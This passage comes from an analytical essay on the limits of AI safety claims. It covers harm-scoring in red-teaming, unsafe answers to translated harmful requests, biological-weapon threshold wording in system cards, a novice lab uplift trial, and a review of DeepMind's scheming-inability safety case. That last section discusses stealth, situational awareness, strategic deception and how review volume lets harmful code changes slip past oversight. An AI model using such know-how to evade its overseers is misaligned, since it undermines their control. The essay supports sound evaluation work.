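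Test results also depend on how answers are judged harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated scoring methods to the same 520 answers from another Meta model. The share scored as harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human reader put it at 5.0%. The method with the lowest figure missed many harmful answers to requests for misinformation. The method with the highest made more obvious mistakes, such as counting refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs. Of the 76 red-teaming papers the team reviewed, 23 did not define harm. Like Pieces Technologies' "severe hallucination rate", a claim of "no harmful answers" therefore depends on how its terms are defined.

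### Harms that the test leaves out

When a developer reports a clean result and states the number of attempts, readers can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate and see whether there were too few attempts. It is much harder for them to tell from such a claim whether the developer tried the wrong things.

Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 show the difference. Directly after the test with 150 refusals, the system card reports another in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic ran 49 other malicious prompts ten times each, and the model refused only 77.8% of the time. Someone who took the first test as a guide to malicious coding requests in general would have expected a failure rate below 2%, but on these prompts it was about 22%. Testing another 10,000 requests like the first 150 would have made that person more confident without correcting the estimate. Anthropic published both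 results, said the first test had become too easy, and reported that refusals rose to 97.35% with extra instructions that it uses in the product. But the claim that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests would still have been true if Anthropic had not run the second test or had not published its result.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* explains that a clean result limits the harm rate only for the mix of requests in the test. It sets no limit on the rate in ordinary use unless the developer assumes that users send a similar mix. To check that assumption, the paper compares two standard test sets with 9,089 real user queries. The test requests resemble each other more than three times as closely as they resemble the real queries. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of those users were not trying to cause harm, and the tests may resemble real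 attacks quite well.

The same assumption limits efforts to predict rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used tests of 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method addresses the shortage of test attempts well, but it requires the 900 requests to come from the same mix as the 90,000.

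*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* argues that the omissions follow a pattern. Test writers choose which harms, attackers and settings to include, and they tend to choose the ones they know. For the standard tests, that means English and the laws and institutions of a few Western countries. Automated attackers cannot detect a missing harm, because that usually takes familiarity with a place where the harm occurs.

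The note supports this with a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment uses 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, along with machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Another model labels each answer as safe or unsafe. The note excludes 25 requests about copyright, because Llama couldn't write fluent song lyrics in Yoruba whether or not it was willing to. On the remaining 75, Llama gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3%). If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 770 experiments.

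That last figure is somewhat too strong because the 375 requests are 75 requests in five translations. Zero failures in 75 English requests is also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%. No native speaker checked the labels, and the model dates from 2024. As the note says, this is only an existence proof that a model can pass an English test and still give unsafe answers to the same requests in other languages.

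The experiment used only harms from the standard list and changed only the language, so it doesn't prove the larger argument. Once someone had thought of adding languages, automatic tools did the rest in about two hours on a laptop, which shows how little time and computing power a developer needs to fill a gap that somebody has noticed. The note is mainly about kinds of harm that nobody on the developer's side would think of, and the experiment contains no example of one.

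### Cryptography and medicine

The note's better examples come from older fields. Academic cryptographers spent roughly two decades judging systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that criminals had exploited faulty installation, careless procedures and human error, and had almost never broken the mathematics. The security proofs were correct, but the criminals had no need to attack what they covered. The methods that later led the field to consider more kinds of attack came from people who knew about hardware.

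In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, originally to protect them. The results were sound for the mostly male participants but gave little evidence about anyone else. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, mainly on people with light skin. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues reported that dangerously low oxygen that the device read as normal was nearly three times as common in Black patients as in white patients.

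These histories are part of the note's case for bringing in outside evaluators. The medical cases also suggest that people can apply a scoped claim too broadly even when its limits are available to anyone who looks. The exclusion of women was official policy, so anybody could have known whom the trials covered, and it still lasted 16 years. Researchers had documented the oximeter problem in 2005, long before 2020, and nothing changed. In both cases, doctors relied on the evidence for everyone.

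### Can developers fix failures after release?

Developers can reasonably reply that no test can include everything and that they fix failures once they learn of them. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it tests extensively to "find and patch" ways around its safeguards. It also invites security researchers to report methods they discover after release.

According to the note, patching does work, and its own 9.3% is far below the 79% that Yong, Menghini and Bach measured for GPT-4 in 2023 with harmful requests in less common languages. The models and methods differ, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to patching.

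The note's answer is that a developer can fix only the failures it learns about. Databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so they record fewer harms to people in remote or marginalized groups. Faster repairs therefore improve protection against the harms that people already report. Anthropic's reporting program seems to have the same problem, since it is meant for security researchers who find ways to misuse the model in cyberattacks. A Yoruba speaker who receives dangerous advice is unlikely to use the program. For the most serious harms, a repair after the first incident comes too late.

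This answer depends on two predictions that the note's experiment does not test. According to the note, the answer would be wrong about patching if incident reports showed no bias by language or access and developers fixed failures in other languages as quickly as in English. It would be wrong about automation if an automated attacker with an English-based list found harms specific to a place as often as evaluators from that place do.

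### Which omissions can a reader see?

Some gaps are visible to anyone who reads the claim closely. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 on "several thousand" harmful requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. This result does not cover Hindi, which the card lists elsewhere, along with several dozen others, as a language the model supports. The 0.00 is also rounded, so up to 14 of 3,000 requests could have received harmful answers. The rate was 0.30 when the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks instead of only answering. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's refusals in seven languages, including Hindi but none of the other four languages in the note's experiment.

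Trajectory Labs did not manage to produce a working cyberattack with Fable 5.1 "alone", but in four sessions its testers produced one when they also used a second, less capable model. Anthropic discloses this and says it expects weaker models to achieve similar results unaided. Even if Anthropic is right, a summary that drops "alone" would mislead readers about what the testers found.

The note proposes that every published test state which languages, jurisdictions and settings it does not represent. This would save readers from working out the gaps themselves and take developers very little effort. But developers can declare only the exclusions they know about. A Swahili speaker can tell from xAI's list that nobody ran the refusal test in Swahili, but if the people who wrote the test never thought of a kind of harm, both the test and the list of exclusions will omit it.

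## Claims that a model does not help make biological weapons

Developers can't test directly whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, because a successful test would produce one. Instead, they test knowledge, planning and harmless laboratory work, and judge whether the results amount to a dangerous ability. In 2025 the main developers reported this judgment as whether a model had crossed a threshold. The meaning of "not crossed" depended on how each company defined its own threshold.

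### Actor, threat and degree of help

The definitions have three main parts: who gets the help, the kind of threat, and how much help counts. The wordings below come from Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). They are now historical, since all three companies have released much stronger models. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

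| Model | Actor | Threat | Help that would count | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | CBRN weapons | "Significantly" helping them make or obtain weapons and use them | "Sufficiently far away" from the threshold |
| o3 | Novices | Known biological threats | "Meaningfully" helping them create one | "On the cusp" of the threshold |
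| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A "low-resourced actor" | A mass-casualty event | "Significantly" assisting, so that the ability to cause one rises substantially | Threshold not reached |

OpenAI's claim depended heavily on which actor it considered. The company reported that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. This makes o3 similar to the hypothetical model M, which helps graduate students but not novices, except that OpenAI disclosed the problem. Someone who heard only that o3 was below the "High" threshold would not have learned of it. OpenAI's reasoning is also debatable, because experts start much closer to success than novices, so a little help could matter more.

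The word "known" excludes new kinds of weapon. Futurism reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios the company worried more about people replicating threats that experts already understood. That was a sensible priority, but a summary that drops "known" extends the claim to every biological weapon.

"Meaningfully" and "significantly" are even vaguer, because none of the three definitions quantifies them. They also need a baseline. Anthropic compared its model with the tools available in 2023, and Google compared Gemini with using no generative AI at all. Fixed baselines like these are better than comparing each model with the previous one, which would let small increases add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold.

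Google used a higher threshold in its explanation than in its definition. The company conceded that Gemini gave "incremental uplift" over searching the internet, but said that the model did not "consistently or completely" get people past the main bottlenecks. That could be true of a model that gets people past most of the bottlenecks most of the time, and such a model might well cause the "substantial increase in ability" that the definition describes.

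Anthropic reasoned similarly. In one of its planning trials, novices with a model did somewhat better than novices without one, but nobody produced a plan free of critical failures, so Anthropic called the total uplift limited. It may have been right, since a plan with one fatal mistake still fails, but a model can help a novice make a better plan even if that plan would still fail.

The label "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) also covers more than the companies tested. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it left nuclear and radiological testing to a US government agency and does not publish the results. A headline that the model was far from the CBRN threshold would cover all four kinds of weapon, though the published test results were only about biological weapons.

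### Strong scores without an explanation

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety work, criticized such claims in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He wrote that the published scores often looked alarming and that the companies rarely explained why they found them reassuring, though he did not argue that the models were dangerous.

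OpenAI reported four biology tests of o3. It said the first was nearly too easy to be useful, and according to Stein-Perlman, o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. Google reported Gemini's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but Sonnet 4 could be less capable and still be dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that one set of biology tests had become too easy for the results to rule out danger, but it reported the same tests for Claude 4 without repeating the warning.

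OpenAI's figures are more mixed than Stein-Perlman's summary suggests. On virology troubleshooting, o3 and some older models beat the human average of 40%. On correcting faulty laboratory protocols, every version scored below the experts' consensus answer (54%), and only o3 with web browsing and without its trained refusals did as well as the median expert (42%). On questions about practical know-how, o3 beat most individual PhD-level experts but not their consensus. A reader could take these results as evidence that o3 still fell short, but OpenAI did not say which score its conclusion depended on or what score would have changed it, so the main complaint still holds.

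Anthropic argued that beating experts on written tests may not translate into real ability, because laboratory work takes hands-on skill that the tests don't measure, though it said it was unsure how much this skill matters. This is a real reason to discount high scores, but it also makes the tests much less useful. A low score may only reflect poor testing, so if a high score does not show danger, the published scores are weak evidence either way about whether a model is dangerous.

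The second half of the critique was that the testing was poor. The clearest example comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks unrelated to biology. Anthropic scored the model informally called Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on a subset of the tasks, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already reached 0.51 with the same model on the same subset. Anthropic scored its newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0.24. The gap between the two testers' results for the same model was therefore ten times as large as the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

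Anthropic said in its system card that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in its internal infrastructure, and that it hoped to reduce these differences. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allows that there may be a good reason for it. Either way, someone who compared only Anthropic's two scores would have concluded that both models were weak, even though another tester had already recorded a score more than twice as high for the older one.

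Google first scored Gemini 2.5 Pro on single attempts at RE-Bench and got about 0.15. It then recalculated the score with METR's method, which takes several attempts into account, and reported 0.73 in its revised card. Elsewhere, the revised card still contains the statement that the model achieves roughly 10–30% of human expert performance, and its conclusion that the model was below the threshold did not change.

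Meta's case was more extreme. The company used low test scores to argue that its models posed little cyber risk. Outside researchers then repeated the tests with better elicitation and raised one score from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks the model was harmless anyway, which would mean Meta's conclusion was true even though its tests could not support it.

OpenAI acknowledges in the o3 card that its results are a lower bound on what the models can do. Such results can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but to show that it lacks one, the developer must also explain why better elicitation would not have changed the result.

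### What the model reports left out

Later that year, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic check in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. They compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard that all three researchers had helped write. STREAM's criteria include whether a developer explains which threat a test is relevant to, how many questions it has, how the testers drew out the model's ability, how uncertain the score is and how well people do on the same test.

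For each chemical or biological test, the researchers marked every applicable item as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Usually two of them marked the items separately and then all three settled any disagreements, but only one made the first assessment of Google's report. They then sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before publishing.

The o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report reached 11 of 23 at best, and Google's 5 of 19. Of the 23 items that the researchers counted, 16 were at least partly satisfied by one or more reports, so companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. No report satisfied the other seven. The most important of these were an example question, a full description of the elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would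 have led the company to a different conclusion, which Stein-Perlman had asked for.

An omission can change what a reader believes about a model's abilities. Google compared Gemini only with older Gemini models, which showed progress but not how good the model was. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was roughly level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of those.

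OpenAI's virology result is less obviously misleading. The company used a version of the test with one correct choice per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version hid this improvement, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. The test's makers published their recommendation after OpenAI's report came out.

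Developers have good reasons for some omissions. They may want to avoid helping attackers, giving away commercial secrets or letting test questions leak into training data. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish one example question with the sensitive part blacked out, and let an independent party see the full elicitation method and vouch for it.

The companies wrote the reports in this comparison before STREAM existed. The researchers chose them partly for their detail, so other developers probably reported less. The comparison leaves out red-teaming and trials with human participants, which Anthropic relied on.

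### From "the model cannot" to "the safeguards suffice"

Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, but that there was a "substantial probability" its next model would need stronger safeguards. It launched that model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons.

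The reasons were partly comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from earlier models. The wording of the threshold also changed slightly. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card described help to create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, while the report on Opus 4 described help in obtaining, producing *or* deploying them. This may have been loose drafting, but it made the threshold easier to cross, because a model could meet it by helping with only one stage.

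In June, OpenAI executives said they expected some successors of o3 to reach the "High" level, according to Fortune (2025). In July the company treated a new product as if it had reached that level, though it said in the system card *ChatGPT agent* that it had no "definitive evidence" of this. By late summer, Google and xAI had also said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities.

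Press coverage sometimes dropped this caution. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presents the increased risk as a fact in its headline, though OpenAI had only assumed it as a precaution. The article's first sentence says only that the model "might" raise the risk. Dropping a qualifier can therefore make a model sound more dangerous, not just safer.

Under the new position, a company that could not rule out danger had to act as if the danger were real, which was more honest about uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned this decision too, asking whether Anthropic's tests supported adding the protections. The reassurance now depended on a different claim, that the company's safeguards would stop people from using any dangerous capabilities the model had.

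A developer has to guard against two routes to misuse. Someone might get dangerous answers through the ordinary product, so the developer filters its answers. Anthropic's own policy, for instance, requires it to show that its protections are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Someone might also steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run a copy without any filters.

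In 2025, Anthropic said it was highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal its model weights, including organized criminals and corporate spies. But its security standard did not cover insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic added this exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it could not have met the earlier version.

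The exclusion is wider than it looks because it may apply to many employees, and an outside criminal who takes over one of their accounts gets the same access. A company could therefore meet the standard for "organized cybercrime groups" even if such a group could still get in through employees the standard excludes.

Even so, Anthropic's wording was specific enough for critics to see which attackers it left out. OpenAI said that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks without specifying any attackers, so critics could not identify a similar omission in its statement.

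### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether models help novices in the laboratory came after the leading developers had largely stopped relying on the claim that they don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to teach themselves basic techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers, so the trial measured the models' abilities rather than the effectiveness of their safeguards.

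Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but nobody taught them how to reach those goals or which materials to use. The tasks simulated stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence and used only harmless materials. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard. Before starting, the researchers publicly registered their main outcome, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

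The results for single tasks below come from a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
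| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the interval allows a rate with AI from about 1.6% to 17%.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

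The other results lean toward a modest benefit. The largest difference in success rates was in keeping cells alive, but it fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rates was significant, at 80% against 63%. The researchers did not adjust for having tested several tasks. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, such an adjustment turned a significant gain for experts into "no significant effect". The cell result is therefore only suggestive evidence of a benefit.

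After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The main result's interval has the same upper end, but it is for a different quantity, and only the main result comes from an analysis that the researchers had fixed in advance. They also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

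It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall the models caused. They often gave wrong advice about which DNA sequences and materials to use. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive, which makes it less likely that extra use alone would have helped. Four hours of training may not have been enough for anyone to learn to use AI as effectively as possible.

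### Which headlines does the trial support?

| Possible headline | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Mid-2025 AI gave novices no significant advantage in completing core lab tasks" | Supported. This is the main result. |
| "AI did not make novices several times more successful" | Reasonable for these models and tasks, since both intervals end at 2.62. |
| "AI makes no difference to novices in the lab" | Not supported. The trial could easily have missed a useful benefit. |
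| "AI makes novices 40% more successful" | Not supported. The interval includes no effect and a loss. |
| "AI can't help people make biological weapons" | Not supported. The trial had no experts, and participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain supplies. |

The researchers wrote that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. This is slightly too strong if it refers to the core tasks, because the main interval includes a rise from 6.6% to 17%, which would be substantial. Active Site's summary is harder to misread because it says there was no statistically significant uplift across the core tasks but there were signs of higher completion rates on individual ones.

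In the same month, a different choice of tasks led to nearly the opposite headline result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The study gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices limited their performance. A developer could truthfully cite either study to describe what AI does for novices in biology. Together, the studies support Anthropic's earlier argument for discounting written tests, at least for people with no laboratory experience.

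The trial did change some experts' minds. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people somewhat lowered their risk estimates because of the result. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters agreed more closely about biological risk after seeing the result and each other's predictions. The forecasters also expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

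The same author warns that the trial directly covers only one threat model, a novice working at the bench. Trials may also underestimate a model's real-world effect, since users outside a trial have months to learn how to use the model and other people build tools on top of it. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. Its results describe AI in the summer of 2025 and should not be applied to the models of late 2026.

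### How a 2026 system card words the claim

The question has since moved from novices toward experts. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* described a search for ways the model might give "threat actors meaningful uplift", a phrase that could include experts. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial with 33 biologists trained to PhD level. Those with AI scored significantly higher on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario than those with only the internet (0.64 against 0.37). Even the best plans were not fully workable, so Anthropic could still say that the help had not been enough, but it could no longer say that its models didn't help.

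## Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming and the advice to narrow it

Claims about biological weapons concern human misuse of a model, but Google DeepMind has also made a claim about what a model might do on its own. In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published a safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were *misaligned*, meaning that it pursued goals its developers had not intended.

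DeepMind assumed the worst about the model's goals and argued that the model was not capable enough for them to matter. This avoids the much harder task of proving that the goals are the right ones.

### The argument

A misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to *scheme* successfully, that is, to pursue its goals covertly. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines *stealth* as the ability to get around basic oversight, and *situational awareness* as a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in.

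DeepMind's argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm.

To support the premise about stealth, DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to hide its actions as well as those employees do. DeepMind then tested the model to show that it lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. In one awareness test, the model can finish its task only if it notices that its settings limit the length of its answers and changes those settings. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, solved three of 11 awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges.

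### How the outside review worked

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They came from the research groups Arcadia Impact and SaferAI and from City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, and some had never worked on a safety case. Unlike METR in its reviews of Anthropic, they had little contact with the developer. DeepMind explained the main claim to them beforehand and could comment on a draft.

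The reviewers first read the case separately so they would not influence each other. They then applied Assurance 2.0, a method that breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and searched each part for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false, or a step in the argument might fail, even though the evidence is accurate. If engineers argue that a bridge is safe because its steel passed a strength test, one defeater is that they tested the steel only in warm weather. Under this method, a safety case is incomplete until its authors have answered every defeater or explained why they accept the remaining risk.

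The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had acknowledged in its paper. DeepMind maintained that its case would still hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

Some of the most serious defeaters concern the premise that a model would need both abilities. DeepMind cited two works as showing expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness. One of them, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, argues that awareness makes deception possible, but it also describes ways for a model to go wrong without any awareness. DeepMind did not mention these, so a reader who relies on the citation gets a half-truth, though quite possibly an unintended one.

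The reviewers challenged the analogy with employees by citing two software accidents in which ordinary checks failed even though nobody was hiding anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release.

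These examples are weaker than they look because both were accidents, while DeepMind's analogy was about deliberate sabotage. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, which they had to set because DeepMind's paper did not define the term.

### A claim broader than its argument

The first defeater on the list concerns the main claim. In DeepMind's summary diagram, the claim is that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The diagram omits the words "via scheming" and replaces the abstract's "almost certainly incapable" with the stronger "could not". It also omits that the argument is about use inside the company, though the paper does not specify whether that means DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

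The reviewers looked for routes to severe harm that the broad claim would rule out but the argument does not address. In one scenario, an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access to important systems. The assistant changes some settings, a colleague approves the change without seeing the danger, and Google Cloud fails for airlines, hospitals and payment companies. The model only needs to be able to write and change code, so DeepMind's tests could be entirely right about stealth and situational awareness without making this outage less likely. The reviewers considered the scenario moderately plausible without extra safeguards.

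DeepMind apparently made the claim broad on purpose. As the reviewers understood its explanation, DeepMind assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned or scheming. The broad claim therefore depends on how well the oversight works, and the reviewers found that DeepMind had offered little evidence on that point beyond the analogy with employees.

### Narrow the claim or extend the argument?

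The reviewers advised DeepMind to either state the mechanism and scope in the main claim or add arguments for the other routes that the broad wording implies.

A narrower claim might read, "Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside Google DeepMind under the oversight described here, almost certainly could not cause severe harm through scheming." Someone could write that in a few minutes. A specialist would see that it does not cover mistakes, misuse or outside customers, and could ask whether anyone has studied those. The original wording might have led them to assume that someone had. The narrower claim is an improvement, but it would not prevent the outage, and DeepMind would know no more about that risk.

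To extend the argument to the outage, DeepMind would have to show, for example, that coding assistants have only the access they need and that human reviewers catch dangerous changes. This would take much longer than narrowing the claim, and DeepMind might find that the reviewers miss too many. Since either change would make the claim match the argument, a developer in a hurry has good reason to narrow the claim, even though only extending the argument could uncover a danger that the developer did not know about.

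The reviewers offer narrowing the claim as a remedy for four of the 20 defeaters. DeepMind could remove all four this way without running new tests, but the final claim would then cover only scheming, in one environment, with specified oversight, by a model without the tools and memory it has in real use.

The reviewers' ratings of the evidence also show what a developer gives up by narrowing a claim.

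| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the aware behavior that these tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The tests support the narrow claims better than the broad ones, but someone deciding whether to use the model needs to know whether the broad ones are true. In the awareness tests, nine of the 11 tasks are variations on one problem, where the model must change a configuration file before it can finish. A model could fail all nine because it is bad at using tools, even if it understands its situation well.

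Adding "via scheming" would not make DeepMind's claim true either, because the narrower claim would still depend on the weak evidence in the table and on the disputed premise that a schemer needs both abilities.

### Does oversight work as well on AI as on employees?

In August, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reexamined DeepMind's safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Barrett and Bloomfield had both worked on the April review, so this is not an independent second opinion. The team imagined a robotics company that wants to use a coding assistant based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people, and asked whether the company could rely on DeepMind's case.

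Part of the work was a search for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough to be useful. (The idea comes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.) A subway map is a good example, because it gets the distances wrong but still takes passengers to the right station. The team tested four simplifying assumptions from DeepMind's case:

- Stealth in an AI is equivalent to stealth in a human.
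- Oversight works as well on AI as it does on people.
- Situational awareness consists of three particular components.
- A model without stealth and situational awareness cannot cause unacceptable harm.

None of them qualified as true enough. The team found too little evidence for three of them and replaced the one about oversight.

DeepMind's bar of top human-level stealth depends on the assumption about oversight. But AI systems work faster than people and produce more. Suppose an engineer can carefully check 20 changes to a program each day. That is enough to check every change from a colleague who submits 20, but only 10% of the changes from a coding assistant that submits 200. A harmful change might then get through with much less stealth than a human saboteur would need. In that case DeepMind set the bar too high, and a model well below it could still be dangerous.

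Barrett and colleagues withdrew the assumption because no measurement could count for or against it. They replaced it with the claim that the company's checks will catch some minimum share of the harmful changes that testers plant, without too many false alarms. This claim is much better because a test could prove it wrong, but the team has not yet set the minimum or gathered any evidence.

Narrowing DeepMind's main claim to scheming would have left this assumption in place, because the argument about scheming depends on it. A reader could know exactly which risk the claim covered without noticing that the claim relied on untested oversight.

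The assumption also affects what "could not" means. If the model is harmless only while people supervise it, the claim describes the model together with its supervisors. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that DeepMind's "inability" case was about control. The robotics company would get the model without DeepMind's oversight, and it would have seen the problem immediately if the claim had stated that oversight as a condition.

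The team's own safety case has a similar gap between its main claim and its argument. The team claims that the coding assistant has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. It assigns half of that risk to human malice, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter to scheming, then leaves malice and mistakes to separate safety cases outside the project. Three quarters of the permitted risk therefore depends on arguments that are not in the paper.

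The team labels these omissions clearly, and the exercise was meant to test a method, not to approve a product. But a manager who read only the main claim would think the paper had argued for all of it. The paper's warning signs include a safety case that is coherent only because someone has narrowed the boundary of the system.

### DeepMind's position

In DeepMind's defense, it published both the argument and the tests, which made the criticism possible. The reviewers praised its openness and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field. They held the case to the standard for deploying a model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* described the company's thresholds for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". A broad claim is easier to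 excuse in a research template than in a deployment decision. The published review contains no point-by-point reply from DeepMind.

By November 2025, Google was stating the argument more narrowly. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, it wrote that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. But the same report describes outside tests in which the model showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google responded that the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness, so this was "very unlikely to cause severe real world harm". That conclusion covers severe harm in general, although Google's argument applies only to the three kinds of sabotage.

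Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google will regularly assess the remaining risk from a model once it has enough stealth and situational awareness that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This includes risk from high-risk uses inside Google. The assessments may consider the model's tendencies and Google's defenses as well as the model's abilities, which makes them broader than the original safety case. The framework is dated ten days before the review, so it was not a response to the published version.

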